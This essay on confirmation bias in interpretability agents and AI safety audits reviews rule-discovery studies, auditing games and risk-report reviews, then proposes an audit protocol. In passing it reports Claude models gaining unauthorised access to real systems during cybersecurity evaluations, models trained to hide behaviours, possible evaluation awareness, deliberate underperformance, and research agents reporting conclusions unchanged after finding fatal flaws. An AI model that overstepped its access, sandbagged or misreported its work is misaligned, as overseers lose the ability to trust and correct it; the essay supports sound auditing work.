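Jhaveri and colleagues gave the number task to eight language models. They ran three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and counted these as separate models, for a total of eleven. They replaced 2-4-6 with triples that each fit four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", and any of the four could be the hidden rule. In each of 80 games, the model had 45 rounds to state a guess, propose a triple and get a "yes" or "no".

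To measure bias, they had a language model turn each guess into a short computer program that checked whether the next triple fitted it. They then divided the number of triples that didn't fit (negative tests) by the number that did (positive tests), counting only tests up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.30 means three negative tests for every ten positive ones. Wason also checked triples against his students' earlier reasons, so his ratios aren't directly comparable with these.

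With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried prompts based on thinking in opposites or looking for two rules, DAX and MED, both of which had helped people. With either prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78%, the highest score in the study. The table shows simple averages of the published results, with the ratio of negative to positive tests in brackets.

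| | Ordinary prompt | Opposites prompt | Two-rule prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% (0.30) | 55% (0.46) | 57% (0.65) |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% (0.44) | 25% (0.50) | 13% (0.46) |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches the average across both remedies for the models with reasoning. Without reasoning, the opposites prompt helped slightly and the two-rule prompt made results worse. One possible reason is that the model's second rule can simply negate the first, which gives it no second idea to test. In a sample game, the model guessed that DAX meant "the second and third number are equal" and that MED meant they were not.

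Models that ran more negative tests tended to succeed more often, but the ratio explains only part of the difference. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o found 11% of the rules, all on its first guess, before it had tested anything.

The ratio also counts some sensible tests as signs of bias. For example, one set of rules includes both "all prime numbers" and "contains a prime". If the first is true and the model guesses the second, only a positive test can expose the mistake. The success rate is lenient too, because a game counts as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned that guess. An agent labelling a feature has to choose which guess to report, and the success rate doesn't measure that choice.

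### Training a model to test differently

A model can also learn the opposites strategy through fine-tuning (further training), so it no longer needs the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests models chose with the opposites prompt, then trained models to choose similar tests with the ordinary prompt. After training on its own recorded tests, Qwen3-8B did about as well as it had with the opposites prompt. When it trained on tests from the larger Qwen3-32B instead, its success rate almost tripled.

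The fine-tuned models also did better than the originals on a different task, in which the model places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. They did not do as well as models given an opposites prompt written for that task.

Fine-tuning also seemed to help with mathematics. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B that its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times, the original model solved 33% of problems from a 2025 competition and the fine-tuned one solved 60%. Qwen3-32B improved only from 73% to 80%, which could easily be chance. The mathematics experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on ordinary, unprompted games, so the smaller model's gain may come from extra practice at long problems rather than from learning to look for counterexamples.

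### Word games that reward negative tests

Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games in FalsifyBench so that negative tests would usually be the useful ones. A model sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has up to 20 turns to find the hidden category. The items come from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, but the answer is a broader one, such as animals. A model that guesses "vertebrates" can propose trout, frogs and owls for the whole game without getting evidence against its guess. A negative test, such as a beetle, a crab and a snail, would show that the category is broader.

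Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of its games, while the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12%. Of the tests GPT-5.2-Chat ran, 27% were positive, compared with 66–82% for the models without reasoning. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to win fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

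This correlation depends on the design of the games. It shows that some models are much better than others at testing a guess that is too narrow, but not that negative tests are better in general.

Bertolazzi and colleagues checked the design by having GPT-5-Mini classify how each hypothesis related to the true category. For almost every model, more than half of the hypotheses were too narrow, as intended. The share of tests that refuted the hypothesis behind them was 18% for Llama-4-Maverick, about 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.2-Chat still won more games than GPT-OSS-20B, so a model also needs to find a good replacement for each hypothesis it rejects.

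In lost games, models often moved to hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the answer. Some guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of its lost games. However, lost games last longer, so a model has more chances to make a strange guess.

### Newer models and a wrong suggestion

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested several models newer than those in either study. The models had a different task, answering questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by 42 and 43.5 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6, but it didn't fall for Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

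The GPT-5.6 models' errors came mainly from what they searched for. When given the wrong suggestion, their searches were 41 and 55.5 percentage points less likely to find any document that contradicted it. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 found such documents as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 15 points. Xiao and Yu also tried telling models to look for contrary evidence or read both sides. In some cases, the models opened more of the contrary documents but became less accurate.

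Looking up a fact is easier to check than finding a rule, so these results are only indirect evidence about how newer models would test a feature. But they suggest an auditor shouldn't assume that a newer model is free of the problem, or that two models of the same generation share it.

### How MAIA studies a neuron

Interpretability agents face a harder task than these games, because nobody tells them whether their final answer is right. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which explains parts of image models. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images, to write a short program that runs an experiment. Software runs the program and returns the results, which GPT-4V uses to write the next program.

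MAIA often begins with the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. It can then generate new images or edit existing ones. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

Its labels predicted neurons' responses better than those of a system that labels the top images in a single pass, and often about as well as labels from human researchers who used the same tools. But the test was fairly easy because it compared images that fitted a label, such as "intricate masks", with unrelated ones, such as a red bus or a field of flowers. A red bus would rarely expose a label that was only slightly wrong, and the request for a soup recipe in the auditor's log had the same weakness.

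Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA sometimes accepts a hypothesis after one successful test. If it generates an image that activates the neuron more strongly than any of the original 15, it may base its label on that image and stop testing. In one case, it did this with an underwater scene and gave a label that was much too specific. A few more images might have shown that the neuron responded to something broader.

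To limit confirmation bias, MAIA's developers gave it a tool that has a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images. The new instance isn't given the hypothesis or the earlier results, so they can't influence its description. This helps with biased interpretation, but it doesn't make up for tests that MAIA never ran. MAIA also decides when to use the tool, and tends to do so when earlier hypotheses have failed or the images are complicated. It may therefore skip the tool when an early guess seems to be working, which is when an independent description would be most useful. The developers measured the value of some of MAIA's other tools by removing them, but didn't test this one that way. They conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

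### Agents that check their own conclusions

SAIA, a later agent, has to test its conclusion before it can finish. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built it to find out what an image model relies on when it recognises an object (*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, 2025). In one example, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears mainly in educational settings. To test this, a separate language model described some teddy bears in such settings and others elsewhere, and an image generator drew them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. Here, it noticed that the highest scores came from images of children playing with the bear.

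Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models that they had built to have a known dependence. Its conclusions became more accurate over successive rounds, and it usually stopped after two to four. It did better than a method that ran ten agents like MAIA independently and kept the best answer, so extra attempts alone don't explain the benefit.

Another ten models each depended on two properties. Five required both properties, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both in four of these models. In the other five, either property was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. An agent without the final check found both in none of the ten.

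Klayman and Ha's analysis could explain this difference. If a high score requires both properties, "wooden benches" is too broad, and a wooden bench in a park will expose the mistake by getting a low score. If either property is enough, "wooden benches" is too narrow. Every wooden bench will get a high score, and SAIA will notice the mistake only if one of its other benches is on a beach. Even then, averaging the group's scores may hide a single high one. So an agent can run both positive and negative tests and still miss the case that would expose its mistake.

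In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) applied a similar approach to language model features. Their agent, InterpAgent, considers several labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then scores the label on seven measures. It revises the labels based on the weakest scores. The original label for one feature described talk about technology and troubleshooting, but the revised labels correctly described the feature as responding to informal French.

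A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But revised labels had an advantage, because up to four of them competed with one original. With four revisions, one of them would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent had also guided its revisions with the same measures used to rank the labels. A fairer test would compare one final label with the original on new prompts.

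If two different labels score about equally well, InterpAgent reports that the feature has more than one meaning. That may be true, but the scores could also be close because the agent failed to find a test that distinguishes the labels.

### Problems with grading an agent

One way to evaluate an agent is to see whether it reproduces published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an agent that explains the components of known circuits. In each round, the agent lists three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments, including activation patching. Its explanations often matched those of human researchers across six tasks. But the same language model, Claude Opus 4.1, did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one pass.

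The agent's extra experiments may have added little, or the score may have missed what they added. Haklay and colleagues saw the agent try new kinds of sentence to find out whether a component's behaviour was general, but the score was based only on the final explanation, so a lucky guess would get the same mark as a careful investigation that reached the same explanation.

The agent may also have known some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for the task with Mary and John, it listed the components and their roles without running anything, though it had never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments. To find out whether it was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its explanations became much worse once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using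 the evidence to some extent. An auditor could shuffle her own agent's results in the same way. If the agent still gives a feature the same label, the label didn't come from the experiments.

Published explanations can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word piece, but in a sample of 150 texts, it attended most to the previous one only 42% of the time. A grader relying on the published explanation would have marked down an agent that reported this.

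### Objections that change nothing

An agent may also find a serious problem and then ignore it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., August 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks from several sciences. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged.

In one run, an agent compared ways of forecasting the energy needed for heating and cooling. It reported that a simple model's error was 22.4% lower than a neural network's. But the network had barely learned anything, explaining less than 8% of the variation when, as the agent noted, more than 60% was typical. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review, yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network or adding a simple forecast as a comparison would have taken little work.

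Agents also made mistakes before they had any results. In 52.5% of runs, an experiment didn't test the intended hypothesis, and in 44.6% the agent set a criterion for rejecting its hypothesis that the results were very unlikely to meet. An agent that makes these mistakes can run many tests with little chance of finding its hypothesis wrong.

A language model classified the failures, and its agreement with human experts was good but imperfect (0.75, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the category that includes ignored flaws, because identifying them takes more judgement. The tasks also weren't about interpretability. Still, the pattern appeared in all eight agents, and even a much lower rate would matter in a safety audit, where a reader may see only the summary.

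### Prompts, readers and logs

The opposites prompt is the best starting point for an auditor who uses an agent. It raised average success for models with and without reasoning, while the two-rule prompt helped only models with reasoning. The two-rule prompt also needs a hypothesis with a clear opposite, and "concealment" doesn't have an obvious one. The auditor could also tell the agent to predict each result before running the test. If she suspects that the feature responds to confidential material, she should name that rival hypothesis in the prompt.

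She should test the prompt on features whose triggers she already knows, and judge it by how many labels are correct. Counting negative tests isn't enough, because Xiao and Yu found that models could look at more contrary evidence and still become less accurate.

The software should require a fresh instance of the model to read the results, rather than leave that choice to the agent. For a steering experiment, the software could mix the steered answers with answers steered along random directions, remove the labels and ask the fresh instance to rate how evasive each one is. A different model can then review the argument, since two instances of one model may share blind spots. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes an agent system that works roughly this way. One agent checks the experiments and tests whether supported conclusions still hold with other methods, datasets or models.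 If a result fails these checks, a model from another developer helps decide what to revise.

The software should also log every run automatically, with its hypothesis and prediction. MAIA chooses which results to record and can't use the rest in later experiments, so a result that contradicts its hypothesis can be lost.

The log should also include objections. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report until the agent has dealt with any fatal flaw it found, though they haven't tested this. The agent would have to run another test or weaken its claim. An agent that has to answer its own objections might raise fewer of them, so the separate reviewer should be able to add some. The auditor should add her own rival explanations too, because the software can't flag a hypothesis that no one has written down.

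## A testing protocol for safety audits

Interpretability papers usually claim to have found something, whereas safety audits often conclude that a problem is absent because the auditors looked for it and didn't find it. But "this model doesn't conceal information from its users" is also a hypothesis, and an auditor can wrongly confirm it. This mistake is worse than a false alarm, which only takes the developer some time to investigate, because it leads the developer to release a model that conceals information.

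If the model conceals something in one conversation in a thousand, nearly every conversation the auditor tries will be clean even though her claim is false. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one. Let p be the probability of a problem before the audit, and d the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

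p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10%. Finding no problems lowers this to 1.1% if the audit detects such problems 90% of the time, but only to 8.2% if it detects them 20% of the time. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a similar point from Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

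Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that it was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave the clean result itself little weight because they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

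### The steps in order

The protocol below is for an auditor who wants other people to rely on her explanation. Earlier in an audit, trying to refute every idea can do harm, as it did for the science students in Garavan and colleagues' experiment.

1. State the claim and its scope.
2. List rival explanations.
3. Tabulate what each explanation predicts for each possible test.
4. Choose tests on which the predictions differ.
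5. Write down what result would count as failure.
6. Run controls, including one on a model that is known to have the problem.
7. Have someone else try to break the claim.
8. Report the predictions that failed.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, and none of those studies tested the whole sequence.

### The claim and its scope

The claim "the feature detects concealment" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the feature fires in at least 90% of English customer-service conversations in which the model withholds a fact the user asked for, and in at most 10% of the others. The auditor should also name the model version, since further training may change what the feature does.

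Few safety claims are this definite. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, is a partial exception. It divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, and a critic can attack each separately. They are based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them.

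An auditor can state an audit's scope carefully and still miss part of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it.

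Sometimes the evidence comes only from tests, but the claim covers real use. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean audit supports only the claim that the model behaves well when tested.

### Where rivals come from

People think of few explanations on their own, and the debugging studies suggest that most of their first guesses are wrong. Researchers often recommend using interpretability tools to generate hypotheses, arguing that a tool can suggest a good one even if nobody should trust its output alone.

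In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question how much the tools add when an auditor is explaining a behaviour she has already seen. They took four published cases in which researchers had found a cause using a tool that describes activations in words. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two Claude models trained before the cases were published, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

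This is a small test, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have given hints unintentionally. Still, it takes little effort to ask a language model for twenty rival hypotheses before opening any other tool. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to include a roughly correct one, though the auditor would still have the harder job of identifying it.

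Tools are more useful when nobody has noticed a problem yet. Researchers study this situation with auditing games, in which auditors look for a problem that others have deliberately trained into a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such games. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

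The agent found one model's subtle hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But two tools that used only prompts did better, each succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts.

A tool's suggestions can also crowd out an auditor's own ideas. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in staged conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries were better at finding one behaviour, deferring to mistaken users, which they found in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents without them.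 But they were worse at finding a hidden concern with animal welfare, which they found in 37 attempts, compared with 60. An auditor can reduce this risk by listing her own rival hypotheses before she looks at a tool's suggestions.

### What each explanation predicts

In this invented version of the example, the auditor considers three explanations for her feature. She gives a probability of 0.6 to concealment, 0.2 to fiction (the feature fires when the model tells a story or plays a role) and 0.2 to secret-related words such as "confidential". For each possible test, she estimates the chance that the feature would fire under each explanation.

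| Test | If it tracks concealment | If it tracks fiction | If it tracks secret-related words | Concealment, if the feature fires | Concealment, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a spy, the model hides a secret code from the user | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The model discusses secrets honestly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| The model writes a story about a picnic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
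| In a support chat, the model leaves out a fee | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. To update on a result, she multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of that result if the explanation is true, then divides by the total. If the feature fires during the honest discussion of secrets, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for concealment, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for fiction and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for secret-related words. These add up to 0.26, so the new probability of concealment is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. If the feature doesn't fire, it is 0.54/0.74, or 0.73.

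Repeating the spy prompt doesn't help her choose among the three explanations, because they all predict the same result. The support chat is the most useful test in the table. It is a positive test that separates concealment from both rival explanations, whereas each of the two negative tests rules out only one rival.

If the auditor runs the three useful tests and each result favours concealment, the probability of concealment rises to 0.99. This figure assumes that her list of explanations is complete. Suppose she had included a fourth explanation, that the feature responds to talk of money, and had given it a prior probability of 0.1, scaling the others down. This explanation makes the same predictions as concealment on all three tests, so the same results would leave concealment at 0.84, and repeating the tests could hardly raise it further. To distinguish the two explanations, she would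 need a new test, such as a support chat in which the model states the fee openly.

The calculation also treats each result as independent of the others, which the results of twenty rewordings of one fee prompt would not be.

### Testing explanations by editing prompts

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system that runs discriminating tests by editing prompts. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. One explanation was that the parameter names had misled it. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

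CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour of this kind in real conversations. For each case in the evaluation data, an agent runs 10 to 15 experiments, with instructions to refute the main competing explanations as well as confirm the favoured one. When another agent made an experiment's edit in its own way, roughly a tenth of the results didn't reproduce, and roughly a tenth of the remaining edits had changed more than one thing.

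Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether reading a model's activations could replace such experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some versions of the test, Claude could also use one of three tools on the model that had produced the transcript. One tool was a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, and the other two describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions, whether Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them.

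The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the output of one of the description tools included a statement that the one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who reads "secrecy" and "evasive answer" in a tool's output therefore still doesn't know whether one led to the other.

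The experiment excluded ablation, steering and patching, because intervening on the model would be close to running the test whose result the predictor had to guess. It also covered only behaviours whose causes a prompt edit can reveal. Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditors need interpretability most where no such edit exists, for example to learn whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested. The tools' failure on the easier cases suggests they may also fail on these harder ones, but does not prove it.

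### What would count as failure

Suppose the feature fires during the honest discussion of secrets. The auditor might then decide that a real concealment feature could fire on such a discussion 40% of the time, not 10%. With that change, the probability of concealment falls from 0.6 to only 0.55, instead of to 0.23. She may be right about the 40%, but she can no longer tell whether she believes it because of the evidence or because it saves her explanation.

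She can prevent this by writing down the estimates and a decision rule before the test. For example, she could decide to drop the label "concealment" if the feature fires in six or more of 20 varied honest discussions. If her 10% estimate is right, the feature would reach six by chance about 1% of the time. If it responds to secret-related words and fires 90% of the time, it would almost certainly reach six.

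She also has to decide in advance how she will measure the result. CHIVE chooses one yes-or-no question about the behaviour before its experiments begin, and a separate model answers that question for every response.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) shows why a pass mark alone isn't enough. McCann tried to explain a small network that tracks nested brackets, and set four pass marks before his analysis. His explanation had to match the network's outputs and its weights, and predict the effects of patching and of ablation with a correlation above 0.99.

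The explanation failed the test on outputs, with an error 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three tests, but McCann says it could not have failed them. He had built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. His planned method for predicting the effects of interventions had done badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks, so he replaced it with one that is mathematically equivalent to measuring those effects. This made the test trivial, though he kept its 0.99 threshold.

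McCann lists only one deviation from his published plan, a change to the network's training, but he also describes replacing the planned prediction method and the planned source of the explanation. He gives sensible reasons for all three changes in the paper, but someone who saw only "three of four passed" would be badly misled. Before running a test, an auditor should ask whether a wrong explanation could pass it.

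The pass marks were still useful because they kept McCann from treating a weak result as rough agreement. When he used his explanation of one network to predict the effects of interventions on separately trained copies, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. He looked for a reason and proposed that the copies perform the same computation in rotated coordinates.

### Controls for the whole audit

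The auditor needs the usual controls on her interventions, such as random directions and off-target prompts. To claim that a problem is absent, she also needs to know whether her methods would find it in a model that has it. Auditing games give a rough idea of this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective in a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. In another game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors limited to prompting the models failed to identify the ones trained to deliberately underperform.

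The 56 models in AuditBench allow a closer comparison of methods.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied openings, written by another model, for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right. In a real audit, nobody could tell the auditor which guess was correct. A stronger agent would probably do better, though, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model.

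The rates also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. The interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it slightly on the hardest. An auditor doesn't know which group her model resembles, so she should test her methods on several kinds of planted problem and rely on the lower figures.

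Even those figures may be too high. Karvonen and colleagues note that a planted behaviour often shows up in a model's activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. The causes of natural behaviour are in the prompt itself, so they don't stand out.

An auditor should also run the same audit on a model without the suspected problem. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and auditing agents wasted time on these false leads. If an ordinary model confesses under the same steering, a confession from the model under audit is weak evidence of misalignment.

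Known failures can serve as a control when auditors cannot plant new ones. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring but limited, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so an undiscovered incident elsewhere might look different.

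### Someone to break the claim

In Cowley-Cunningham's experiment, people were more willing to reject a hypothesis when it was someone else's. The study was small, but a second person may also help in a more practical way, by pointing out rival hypotheses or records the auditor has missed. Anthropic discovered its overlooked transcripts while assembling material to share with METR, before METR had reviewed any of it.

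How much an outside reviewer can find depends on what she can see. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer with only a report can judge the reasoning and ask what the methods would have missed, but she can't rerun a test. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

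METR reviewed a different section of the same report, on AI systems that automate AI research, and had access to a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access mattered.

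An auditor should give her critic the model, the prompts and the full log, not just the finished argument. She should ask the critic to produce a counterexample, because a busy colleague asked only for an opinion may read the report, find it reasonable and approve it.

The auditor can also check whether her explanation gives a critic enough detail to evaluate it. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when something is wrong. To apply this, the auditor could mix a few deliberately false explanations with the real one and count how many the critic catches. If the critic accepts the false ones, her approval of the real one is weak evidence that it is correct.

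### Reporting failed predictions

Lin and Liu's disclosure rules would require researchers to state their assumptions, but readers also need to know which predictions failed. For the concealment feature, a hypothetical report might read: "The feature fired in 18 of 20 support chats in which the model left out a fee, one of 20 honest discussions of secrets, and nine of 20 ordinary stories. It may respond partly to fiction, so the developer shouldn't use it to flag concealment in creative writing." This report restricts the feature's use because of the failure, whereas in many of the AI research runs that Fei and colleagues studied, agents reported a serious flaw but left their conclusion unchanged.

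*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform for results that rarely fit into papers, including negative results, failed replications and criticisms. It also proposes software that tracks which evidence each claim depends on. If someone later showed that a steering result came from a dormant pathway, an auditor could find every safety claim that relied on that result.

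Readers can also miss the important failure in a long list. The auditor should begin with any failure that would change the developer's decision and leave the rest in the log.

### Cost, checklists and exploration

Many of the tests are cheap. A thorough CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models, excluding the cost of running the model under study. People's time is the larger expense, because someone has to define the claim, think of rival hypotheses and play the critic. It makes sense to save the full protocol for claims that could change a release decision. For a minor claim, naming one rival hypothesis, running one test that distinguishes it from the claim and writing down one criterion for failure would catch many mistakes in an afternoon.

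A harder problem is that people can follow every step without really testing their claim. They can list weak rival hypotheses, set a pass mark that any result would meet, and choose a friendly critic. Lan and colleagues call for shared audit guidelines, such as reporting negative cases and running each method on a baseline where it should fail. But they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want the guidelines to be minimal, open to revision, and only one part of a wider judgement.

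The opening example is the dispute over networks that combine rearrangements. Following the advice to use a baseline might have exposed the problem with the coset experiments if the researchers had chosen the 53-hour networks, which can't use cosets, as their baseline. A network with random weights would also have satisfied the advice but would probably have revealed nothing. A reviewer should therefore ask which wrong explanation each completed step could have exposed.

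Plans fixed in advance are also poorly suited to exploration. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model doesn't know which features she will find, and she can't write predictions for explanations she hasn't thought of. McCann's planned method turned out to be unreliable for his network, so keeping to it would not have helped.

The plan should therefore apply to a claim rather than the whole project. The auditor can explore freely, keeping a log, until she has a claim worth relying on. She then writes the plan and tests the claim on prompts she hasn't used. If she has to change the plan, she keeps the old version and records her reason, so a reader can judge whether the claim passed only because of the change. If she has no time to test the claim before a deadline, she can still report it, as long as she labels it untested and the developer doesn't treat it as a safeguard.
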